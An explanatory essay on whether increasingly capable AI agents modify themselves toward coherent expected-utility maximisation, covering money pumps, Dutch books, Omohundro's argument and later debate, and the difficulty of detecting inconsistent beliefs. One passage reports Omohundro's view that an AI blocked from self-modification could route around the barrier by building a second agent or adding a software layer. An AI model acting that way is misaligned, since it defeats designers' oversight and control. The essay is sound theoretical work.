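# Self-modification toward coherence in increasingly capable bounded agents

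## What is an inconsistency in an agent, and what can it cost?

In decision theory and AI theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of what it wants, such as a person, an animal, a company or a robot. Some theorists expect artificial agents to modify themselves toward coherence as they grow more capable. Such an agent would find and remove contradictions among its own preferences and beliefs, and so act more like the ideally rational chooser of economics textbooks. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this view in talks and papers in 2007 and 2008. He drew on ideas older than AI about what it means for preferences to contradict one another, and why a contradiction can make an agent lose something it cares about.

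### Preferences, utility and expected utility

An agent prefers tea to coffee when it judges tea more desirable, and it is indifferent when it judges them equally desirable. Many economists use "preference" to mean only what an agent chooses or would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice.

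A utility function puts a number on each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. A bare ranking leaves those numbers almost free. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 300. Lotteries narrow the choice. Offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that leads to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam, and vary the probability until the traveller does not mind which it gets. If that happens at a probability of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. (The end points are a matter of convention: with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the numbers describe the same traveller.)

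The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight:

EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. The traveller would give up a guaranteed trip to Bangkok for an 80% chance of Cardiff, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is more than Bangkok's 0.75. It would refuse the swap if the chance were 70%.

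### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries obey a few axioms, the agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility, whether or not it ever computes a utility. The axioms are usually listed as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. They prefer neither, yet they are not indifferent. If the apple costs a penny more, a person who was indifferent will take the orange, but a person with this gap in their preferences still prefers neither. Philosophers disagree over whether rationality forbids such gaps, and whether a capable agent would fill them is a separate question.

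Transitivity is the rule that if an agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C. In Gustafsson's example of a violation, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. If only taste matters to them, they are indifferent to each one-lump change but still prefer three lumps to one. Now suppose the drinker also wants to cut down on sugar, and so prefers the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. They then prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. This is a preference cycle, the most obvious way to break the rule.

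If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires it to prefer some lottery between A and C to B, and to prefer B to some other lottery between A and C. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however tiny, to get the second bar. Gustafsson defends all four axioms but concedes that his case for continuity is weaker than his case for the others.

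Independence is the rule that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two options should not change which one the agent prefers. Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample, and the Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* presents a simple form of it. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). Most people also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 10% chance of $1 million (2A). But 2A is a 10% chance of receiving 1A, and 2B is a 10% chance of receiving 1B, so mixing a 90% chance of nothing into both options reverses most people's preference, which violates independence.

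No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, a preference for 1A over 1B means u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). A preference for 2B over 2A means 0.09 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.1 × u($1 million), and multiplying both sides by ten gives the opposite inequality.

### What an inconsistency can cost

The taxi loop, which Arbital adapts from Omohundro, shows how circular preferences can cost an agent money. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay $50 for a taxi to a city it prefers to the one it is in. It starts in Berkeley and pays $50 to go to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley. It is now $150 poorer, and nothing in its preferences stops it from setting off again. The agent judged each ride an improvement, but if it had stayed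 in Berkeley it would be in the same city with $150 more. The three rides are a dominated strategy, meaning that the agent itself ranks another available plan higher, whatever happens.

The word "poorer" needs some support here, because an agent with inconsistent preferences might have inconsistent preferences about money too. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) supports it with the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, quinces to apples, and any fruit to nothing. If money buys fruit, an agent that pays to go round this cycle gives up fruit it could have bought and gets nothing in return.

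The taxi agent uses up its resources without an opponent. Philosophers call it a money pump when another party arranges the trades and collects the payments. Gustafsson's opening example is a professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean takes a $20 bribe for each swap to a contract the professor prefers, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract and has lost $60.

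Someone who knows all three offers in advance can escape this simple pump by reasoning backward from the last trade. Seeing that the third swap would lead back to the start at a cost, they stop earlier. Gustafsson's reply is a pump that works on agents with foresight, and it carries over to the three cities. The agent is in Berkeley. A trader offers to go away for $50. If the agent refuses, it will get an offer of a free move to San Jose, and if it refuses that too, an offer of a free move to San Francisco. The agent reasons as follows:

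1. At the last offer it would accept San Francisco, which it prefers to Berkeley.
2. So at the offer before, the real choice is between San Jose and San Francisco, and it would take San Jose.
3. So the choice now is between Berkeley with $50 less and San Jose. It prefers Berkeley by at least that margin, and it pays.

It has paid $50 to stay in Berkeley, where it could have stayed for nothing by refusing every offer.

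An agent that makes the Allais choices can also lose money. In Arbital's version, a switch determines whether the agent will play 2A or 2B. It starts at 2A, and the agent pays a penny to move it to 2B. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die. On nine faces, the agent gets nothing wherever the switch is set. On the tenth, the choice is between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back. The loss is two cents, but the same pattern could occur at higher prices, and Gustafsson constructs a variant that exploits agents who foresee the second payment.

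Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to a guaranteed loss. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an agent that is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. The agent regards 51 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. If it buys both, it pays $1.02 and gets back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one of this basic kind can be made against an agent's degrees of belief if and only if they break the rules of probability.

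An agent is coherent, or consistent, when its preferences satisfy the axioms and its beliefs obey the rules of probability. Whether an agent passes this test can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. If the taxi agent treats "Berkeley, having just come from San Jose" as a different outcome from "Berkeley", its cycle disappears. AI Impacts, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, notes that any history of behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that ranks that exact history highest. The axioms therefore exclude something only if we limit which differences count as differences in outcome. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That rule is sensible, but it means that a charge of inconsistency always rests on a judgment about what the agent may reasonably care about.

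### Bounded agents and self-modification

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, so it cannot work out every consequence of what it believes and wants. Every real agent is bounded, and the arithmetic of expected utility shows how much these limits matter.

Suppose that at each of N moments an agent receives one of S possible sensations and takes one of A possible actions. The straightforward way to find the best action is to go through every sequence of actions, of which there are A to the power N, and for each of them every sequence of sensations that might follow, of which there are S to the power N. With about N operations for each combination, the total is of the order of N × S^N × A^N. Take the smallest interesting case, an agent that sees a lamp on or off and can press a button or leave it alone, so that S and A are both 2. The count for different lengths of life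 is:

| Moments (N) | Steps of computation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 |
| 10 | 10 × 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 10.5 million |
| 20 | about 22 trillion |
| 50 | about 6 × 10³¹ |

A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about two million years for the last row. Shortcuts exist where an environment has a simple structure, but a robot with a camera has far more than two possible sensations and runs for more than fifty moments.

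So a bounded agent approximates, and approximation leads to inconsistency. By the rules of probability, two statements together can never be more likely than one of them alone. Arbital describes an agent that estimates a low probability for a mathematical claim. When next asked about the claim together with a lemma that would help to prove it, the agent sees how a proof might go and gives a higher probability. The second estimate is higher because the agent thought a little further, not because it received new evidence about the world, and it never compared the two estimates.

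An agent can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of options. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which works out each sum on request instead of storing a list of sums. It is harder for a bounded agent to have a procedure whose answers all agree when they are given at different times and with different amounts of thought.

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own program, preferences or decision rule. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, treats it as one more action a capable system can take, with unusually lasting effects. A faster algorithm benefits the agent for the rest of its existence, and a mistake that alters its goals does harm, by its present standards, for just as long. A repair is a change that removes an inconsistency. For instance, the taxi agent might stop preferring Berkeley to San Jose. Many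 self-modifications repair nothing, such as those that only make the agent's code run faster. An agent's programmers can also make repairs for it.

### Consistent agents and agents that merely avoid loss

An agent can have inconsistent preferences all its life without losing anything because of them. Suppose the only taxi route in the Bay Area runs from San Jose to Berkeley. The agent pays $50 once to get to Berkeley, which it prefers to San Jose, and stays there. Its preferences still form a cycle, but with no other routes, it can't keep paying to travel in a circle.

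Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival male and attacked it for hours, returning every day for a month. The same disposition would have served the bird well enough against real rivals, which fly away. Omohundro argues that evolution makes animals rational only in situations that actually arise. He expects that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself will look further ahead and remove weaknesses before anything exposes them.

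The same distinction applies to beliefs. The loss in a Dutch book is certain only if someone offers the bets and the agent takes them. The encyclopedia's main entry on Dutch books notes that the agent may never meet a clever bookie, or may decline to bet. The agent is even certain to gain two cents if the bookie buys the two 51-cent bets instead of selling them, because it then collects $1.02 and pays out $1.

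An agent can also protect itself by being resolute, which means carrying out a plan even when it would now rather do something else. A resolute agent in Berkeley can decide to refuse every offer and keep both its money and its cyclic preferences. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice, and that an agent which escapes by changing its preferences has in effect admitted that the old ones were faulty. This has some force as a judgment of the agent's rationality but little as an account of what the cycle costs, since the resolute agent still has its $50.

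Gustafsson holds that whether an agent is rational should not depend on the situations it happens to encounter, so his argument only needs a money pump to be possible. He says explicitly that he is not trying to show that preferences without cycles are useful. Predicting what an agent will lose also requires knowing how likely the damaging situation is and how large the loss would be. According to Arbital, an inconsistency that does no damage may not be worth even a small amount of computing power to remove, and a very advanced agent might keep it.

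## Why would a more capable agent be expected to repair its inconsistencies?

An agent has little reason to remove an inconsistency that never causes a loss. Omohundro expected capable agents to remove their inconsistencies anyway. Later writers kept parts of his argument and weakened others, and they still disagree about how much it predicts.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that self-improving systems converge on one design, the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. Such an agent has a utility function for what it wants and a separate probability distribution for what it believes. He meant the claim to hold wherever a system starts, and in his Singularity Summit talk he named starting points such as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers.

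He saw that the axioms alone could not support this conclusion, because a system with a complicated history may not obey them. So he turned them into claims about waste. Whatever an agent wants to do, it needs space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He defines a vulnerability as anything in the agent that uses up these resources without benefit by the agent's own standards. Examples are the taxi loop and a set of beliefs that lets a bookmaker win however the roulette wheel spins. He then cites a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser.

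An agent could have no vulnerabilities in Omohundro's sense and still not maximise expected utility in the strict sense. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent whose only fault is to violate continuity. For example, someone might prefer two candy bars to one but accept no risk of death to get the second. They would pay a penny to turn a 90% chance of two bars and a 10% chance of death into two bars for certain, and the same penny if the risk of death were one in a million or one in a trillion. The fixed price looks odd, but each payment buys some safety, so the person never faces a certain loss. Bales thinks a capable AI might well have preferences like this, such as one built to promote wellbeing that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

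In a market, rivals profit from finding an agent's inconsistencies, and the losses push the agent toward more rational behaviour. Similarly, an organism that behaves irrationally creates a niche for other organisms to exploit, and natural selection then favours descendants without the weakness. Both processes remove only weaknesses that some competitor already exploits, but Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for and remove the others too.

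He says the system has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He also qualifies the claim in the abstract of his 2008 paper, which his company Self-Aware Systems (2007) posted in advance, writing that AI systems will strive for their actions to *approximate* rational economic behaviour.

In 2012 Omohundro described rational economic behaviour as "a kind of attracting subspace" among minds that improve themselves. In this image, borrowed from the mathematics of dynamical systems, each possible design for a mind is a point in a space, and each self-modification is a step from one point to another. The region of rational designs is attracting if steps taken outside it tend to lead toward it and an agent inside it has no reason to leave. The image describes the direction of change, but not how fast an agent moves or how close it gets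 before the next repair would use more resources than it saves.

Omohundro (2008) thinks that trying to stop a system from modifying itself probably won't work. If the designer blocks access to the machine code, the system could build a second agent to run the computations that it cannot run itself. It could also add a new layer of software on top of its fixed code and modify that layer. Omohundro infers this from the premise that self-modification would serve the system's goals, and had no example of a system that behaved this way.

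### What changes as computing power grows

Full rationality takes more resources than any real agent has, so in 2012 Omohundro defined what it means for a system to be as rational as possible within its limits. He called such a system rationally shaped, meaning that it is the best system a rational designer, or "shaper", could choose from those the limits allow. Evolution shapes organisms, engineers shape AI systems, and a self-improving AI shapes its own later versions.

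In the formal definition, the shaped system is a machine with a limited stock of internal states. Two rules govern it:

- A transition rule T takes the current sensation and the current state and gives the next state: x(t+1) = T(S(t), x(t)).
- An action rule A gives the action that the machine takes in each state: A(x(t)).

Let C be the class of machines that fit within the limits, such as all those with at most a thousand states. The shaper has a utility function U over sequences of sensations, and a probability distribution P for the sensations that would follow from a given series of actions. It picks the pair (A, T) in C that makes this sum as large as possible:

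Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N))

The sum covers every possible sequence of sensations, so it is again an expected utility. But the shaper chooses only once, among whole machines, and the machine it chooses need not calculate expected utility itself.

The lamp and button show how a machine's limits affect the best it can do. Suppose the lamp lights up at random in 70% of moments. A chime rings if the machine presses the button when the lamp is on, or leaves it alone when the lamp is off, and the shaper wants as many chimes as possible. A machine with only one state must do the same thing every time, so its best option is to always press, which rings the chime 70% of the time. Two states are enough to register whether the lamp is on, so the best two-state machine rings the chime every time. Pressing when the lamp is off is a mistake by the shaper's standards, but the best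 one-state machine still does it.

As computing power grows, the best machine changes in kind. Omohundro describes a progression, and for its first four stages he gives a simple environment where that stage already does as well as possible:

| Architecture | What the system does | Where this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Takes the same action whatever it senses | A line of positions with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right: always move left |
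| Stimulus-response | Looks up an action for each sensation and remembers nothing | A grid with a reward at the centre, where the system senses which side of the centre it is on |
| Simple learning | Estimates something its designer did not know, then uses the estimate | Two levers with unknown payoffs: try both, then keep pulling the better one |
| Deliberative | Builds models of its environment and reasons about them | One of many complex environments, too many to store the right responses for each: find out which one it is, then discard the rest |

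A system with still more computing power and a long enough life benefits from modelling and improving parts of its own reasoning, which Omohundro calls meta-reasoning. A self-improving system models all of its behaviour and redesigns itself completely. The final stage is the fully rational system, which works out the best action exactly.

More computing power never lowers the best achievable expected utility, since a system can leave spare capacity idle. The gains usually shrink as computing power grows, because the first increments capture the broad structure of an environment and later ones add only details. Omohundro uses this to explain why insects persist alongside mammals: in a simple enough niche, the benefits of a bigger brain don't justify the extra resources it uses.

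The formula in this definition applies to a shaper that already has a utility function and a probability distribution, and so is already consistent. That suits an engineer who knows what they want, but an agent with circular preferences that tries to shape its own successor has no U to put into the formula. Omohundro does offer a reason for such an agent to get started. In his 2008 talk, he argued that a system able to think ahead will realise that its future versions will modify themselves too, and that those changes will serve its present goals only if it first makes those goals clear. This explains why an agent would want a clear statement of its goals, but not how an agent whose goals conflict would arrive at one.

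### Yudkowsky's weaker claim

In the Arbital article on optimised agents, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency takes too many resources for any bounded agent. He predicts only that if strong and general optimisation has produced an agent, humans will not be able to name in advance a large inconsistency in its behaviour.

Yudkowsky argues that if a person can predict a particular inconsistency, a much more capable agent can find it too, because finding it takes little computation. If the inconsistency is large enough for a person to care about, it also does enough damage for the agent to bother removing it. On this argument, the inconsistencies that remain are either too hard for humans to foresee or too small to matter. He also considers a stronger version, in which someone works out a theory of rationality for bounded agents and advanced agents obey it strictly.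 He finds this plausible but advises against resting practical conclusions on it, because it is so unclear what the theory would be.

An agent doesn't need to care about rationality as such to repair its inconsistencies. An agent that has paid $150 to end up back in Berkeley can notice that it is wasting money and do something different next time. Its programmers may also notice and decide they don't want an AI that spends money this way.

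Training can also make an agent more coherent without anyone noticing an inconsistency. The online essay *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's example of an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that penalises the lost apple makes the habits behind these trades more consistent, and the agent doesn't need a component that checks all its choices against one another. Yudkowsky compares this to a long calculation, which comes out correct because each step follows the rules, even though nobody has checked every step against all the numbers.

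Yudkowsky acknowledges that his claim could fail. Training might produce a very capable agent without removing some particular inconsistency, although the agent would also have to leave that inconsistency in place when it modified itself. An agent might also become capable without being highly optimised if its builders ran known algorithms with a lot of computing power and prevented it from modifying itself or building other agents. Omohundro expects capable systems to get around barriers of this kind. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation, which leaves considerable room for exceptions.

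There might also be a better method than probability theory and expected utility that no human has discovered, and an agent that used it would look inconsistent by our standards. But to predict a specific inconsistency from this, we would need to know the method, and it would have to lead to something like going round the taxi loop. Yudkowsky advises against any way of building AI that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be consistent.

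Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend), gave three more concrete ways Yudkowsky's claim could be false, each with a reason for doubt.

One reason is that the agent's environment may change. No training process can test an agent in every situation, so it may behave inconsistently in situations unlike those it trained on. But if the training covers a wide enough range of situations, the agent may come to maximise expected utility explicitly and keep doing so in new ones. Its utility function there could be very hard to predict.

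An agent may also keep its inconsistencies if its developers deliberately limit how much computing power it uses. The AI researcher Eric Drexler has suggested keeping AI systems safe by optimising them to use few computing resources. If computation is expensive, a system will often do better to accept an inconsistency than to use the computation needed to remove it. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so developers would have to treat it as more expensive than it is, and the first one to stop doing so would gain a competitive advantage.

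Finally, the makers may want the agent to stay inconsistent. Peter Eckersley, another AI researcher, proposed that an AI could handle moral uncertainty by giving each decision to a randomly chosen subagent that represents one moral theory. The AI's decisions would then, by design, follow no single utility function. Dai worries that one subagent might use its turn to rebuild the whole system around its own theory, or that several might agree to merge.

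### Three routes and four conditions

Omohundro writes mostly about agents that repair themselves, while Yudkowsky also considers programmers and training. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, separates the ways an inconsistency could lead to a change in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She starts from the observation that theorems only describe incentives, so someone or something has to respond to those incentives before anything changes. The agent may reform its own preferences. The process that produces the agent, such as a design team or a training procedure that rewards success, may make it more consistent. Or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

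Bales puts most weight on the process that produces the agent. He expects people to put a lot of work into making AI systems capable, developers to keep the more capable systems and drop the rest, and AI itself to help improve later AI. If losing resources to bad trades makes a system less capable, this process should reduce such losses. Bales finds it unclear whether we should also expect an AI to reform itself, though the early argument was that an AI is made of code and so can change itself more easily than a person can.

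*Agency and Coherence* describes how competition favours consistency in a population of simple replicators with random reflexes, each of which changes one situation into another. Replicators whose reflexes lead in a circle waste effort undoing their own work. Others have reflexes that never lead back to an earlier situation, and if these lead to situations that favour reproduction, selection spreads them. Once consistent replicators are common, the pressure toward consistency rises sharply, because they can seek out inconsistent ones and take their resources, whereas an environment without opponents contains traps only by accident. The essay adds that developers mostly train machine-learning models without opponents, so the pressure on these models is weaker.

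Competition does not always remove inconsistency, however, as Bales shows with the example of a company board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member has consistent preferences, but the board decides by majority vote, so it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards vote this way despite ruthless commercial competition. Democracies also compete with other states, although their preferences can change with each government. Bales concludes that the inconsistency does little harm in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. The example is only suggestive, since a board has less power to redesign itself than Omohundro's AI would. But Omohundro also remarked that the irrationality of a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, as it does on this board.

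In her summary for AI Impacts, Grace lists four conditions that must hold, more or less, before an agent changes because of an inconsistency:

1. The agent can detect the inconsistency. This may be difficult if it lies in the logical relations among many preferences that the agent cannot easily inspect.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
3. The prospect of loss motivates the agent to become consistent.
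4. The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition may not hold. The taxi agent thought each ride was worth $50. After the $150 round trip, it could decide that it needs to change its preferences, or that the trip was a good purchase because it consisted of three good purchases. Its circular preferences alone don't determine which conclusion it should draw. A separate, steady preference for money over nothing would give it a reason to reform. Grace doubts that a truly inconsistent creature must want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

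An AI's motive for repairing its beliefs is easier to find than its motive for repairing its preferences. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an AI that keeps making confident and wrong predictions about biology experiments. Good predictions would serve almost any goal the AI could have, so it has a reason to correct itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a capable AI to notice and resolve conflicts among its preferences, but there it has no such shared standard and can judge only by its current preferences.

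The same conditions apply to a maker who might repair the agent. But AI Impacts adds that makers mainly want the agent's preferences to match their own, and that it is unclear whether consistency gives them any further reason to repair it.

### Does consistency predict anything?

Suppose all these conditions hold and a capable agent does come to maximise expected utility. Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that we would still know nothing about how it will behave, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, meaning a complete list of what an agent would do after each possible history, we can define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and any agent that departs from it scores less.

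The taxi agent passes this test too. Over its three rides it scores 3, and an agent that stayed in Berkeley at the first step could score at most 2. Shah's own examples are a robot that twitches constantly, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a list of random actions. All of them maximise a utility function in this sense, and there is no particular way to exploit them because they do not seem to want anything they could lose.

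Shah distinguishes consistency from goal-directed behaviour, by which he loosely means behaviour that looks as though it aims at something. He argues that the danger people fear from advanced AI comes from agents that pursue goals and therefore gather resources and resist interference. Omohundro's argument for that danger starts by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish in the world. On Shah's reading, the theorems then add consistency to goals that the argument has already assumed. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but he notes that this is a fact about what people build and doesn't follow from any theorem. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* disputes his conclusion but calls his argument technically sound.

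The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined whether a stricter definition of an outcome could make the prediction hold. He considered defining an outcome as the state of the world at one moment or as the world's whole history.

If outcomes are momentary states, circular travel looks inconsistent, as intended. But this definition also excludes sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether that has happened. Applied literally, the definition also fails to make circular travel inconsistent, because the traveller comes back slightly older and with memories of the trip, so never returns to exactly the same state.

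If outcomes are whole histories, the book is a legitimate goal, but so is everything else, and Shah's construction applies. Ngo argues that to give the claim content, we would have to count only the differences that humans consider important, and make exceptions even to that. The theorems do not support a claim with so many informal conditions. He would rather stop using formal consistency to predict real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly a matter of judgment.

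Dai proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimising process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Nobody who trains, selects or competes with agents is likely to care which random sequence of twitches a robot produces, so no utility function over these outcomes could favour one sequence over another, and the robot no longer counts as a maximiser. Ngo replied that if the argument now depends on facts about which goals to expect, the theorems add little. Ngo seems right that the predictive information comes from those facts, but Dai's version is still useful because it gives a non-trivial meaning to the claim that a training process will remove inconsistencies.

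### What Grace's reply settles

The first of Grace's two replies to the objection is that Shah's argument concerns logical possibility, while predicting what AI will be like requires probabilities. Consistency may make some behaviours much more likely than others even if it rules none out.

Her second point is that an agent is consistent only if its behaviour fits its own internal preferences and beliefs, so an observer's ability to find a utility function for it is not enough. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then accepts an upgrade with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of events, or that it enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. But if it actually wants the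 user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these differently in each decision, then it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace illustrates the difference with two parked cars. The couple in the first car is happy to sit and talk. The couple in the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the first will probably stay where it is, and the second will probably drive off once the couple has settled the argument. Similarly, knowing about a conflict inside an agent helps to predict that its behaviour will change.

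She also thinks that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed, since an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort. Her example is a company that rotates among three chief executives with different plans, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, not a proven one.

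Shah accepted much of this. He said he had been questioning the step from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about things". He agreed that the argument makes sense for a system that already has goals in some weak sense and will come to pursue them more systematically, although he did not know how strong the effect is. He thought a superintelligent AI would, on balance, be likely to care about things, but that this was not obvious. A superintelligent expert system, which answers questions in a specialised field, might not. He also thought it questionable whether the description fitted GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

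Ngo was less satisfied with Grace's reply because it depends on preferences inside the agent, and nobody can yet say what those are. In a footnote, Grace suggests that an internal state might count as a preference if it tends to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo objects that this defines preferences by behaviour again. He compares utility to health points in a computer game. A character with more health points is harder to kill, and one could prove theorems about health points. They resemble something in real people, since enough injury does kill us, but a surgeon who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about how a liver works. Ngo thinks expected utility has a similarly loose connection to how a real mind works. His objection weakens any attempt to calculate how an agent will change. It matters less for the parked cars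 example, where we can see a conflict without a theory of preferences.

The strength of the pressure is also unknown. Grace notes that humans still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years. She warns against reading too much into this, since well-designed computers have quickly done things that took human evolution and culture that long, and the pressure depends on what machinery an agent has for reforming itself. Humans have little such machinery. Omohundro observed that we do not understand our own mental machine code and have to make do with methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy and hypnosis. An AI might have far better access to itself, but whether it would use that access to repair its preferences depends on the conditions that Grace listed. In her AI Impacts summary, she allows that the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.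 Bales still thinks that the pressure will bring capable AI systems closer to being expected utility maximisers than they would otherwise be, mainly in the situations they are most likely to meet and in those where exploitation is a serious risk, but he leaves open how close they will come.

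## How hard is it to find and repair an inconsistency?

Grace's first condition was that an agent can detect its inconsistency. Detecting one is easy among preferences that the agent can list, and hard among beliefs. Finding the smallest change that removes the inconsistency is hard for both.

Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how fast the best method's running time grows with the problem's size. If the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as n² for a list of n options, the method runs in polynomial time and the problem counts as easy. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists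 believe that none exists. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is unproven.

### Beliefs that clash only as a group

Three councillors, A, B and C, will each vote yes or no on a motion. For each pair of councillors, an agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the two voting differently. Any two of these three beliefs are consistent with each other. For example, suppose B votes differently from both A and C with probability 0.8, and all three vote alike with probability 0.2. This satisfies the beliefs about A and B and about B and C, although A and C then never differ.

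The three beliefs are inconsistent. There are only two ways to vote, so at least two of the three councillors must vote alike, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. The probabilities that each pair differs can therefore sum to at most 2, but the agent's sum to 2.4. For 80 cents each, a bookmaker could sell the agent a bet on each pair that pays $1 if the two vote differently. The agent would pay $2.40 and get back at most $2.

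Checking beliefs three at a time would catch this case, but no fixed size of check catches every case. Suppose there are five councillors and the agent gives each of the ten pairs a 0.65 probability of differing. Any four councillors can split two against two, which makes four of their six pairs differ, so a consistent agent could give each of those pairs a probability as high as 2/3. Every group of four therefore passes. But when all five split, at most six of the ten pairs can differ, with three councillors against two, so a consistent agent could not give every pair more than 0.6.

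### Probabilistic satisfiability

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a list of probabilities is consistent. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) starts with n basic statements, each true or false, which give 2ⁿ possible worlds, one for each combination of true and false. The list assigns a probability to each of m compound statements built from the basic ones. It is consistent if there is a way to spread a total probability of 1 over the worlds so that, for every compound statement, the probabilities of the worlds where it is true add up to its assigned probability.

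Let a(i, j) be 1 if statement i is true in world j, and 0 if it is false. Let π(j) be the probability of world j. The task is to find numbers π(j), none of them negative, with

a(i,1) × π(1) + a(i,2) × π(2) + … + a(i,2ⁿ) × π(2ⁿ) = p(i) for every statement i, and π(1) + … + π(2ⁿ) = 1.

This is a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities, with one column for each world. The three councillors have eight worlds. Swapping every yes for a no makes no difference to who disagrees with whom, so four columns are enough:

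| | All vote alike | A stands alone | B stands alone | C stands alone | Required total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B and C differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A and C differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Some world is real | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the first three rows shows that the last three worlds would need a combined probability of 1.2, which contradicts the bottom row.

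Computers solve linear programs efficiently relative to their size, but here the program grows very large because each new basic statement doubles the number of columns. Fifty basic statements give about 10¹⁵ columns, and a person has opinions about far more than fifty things.

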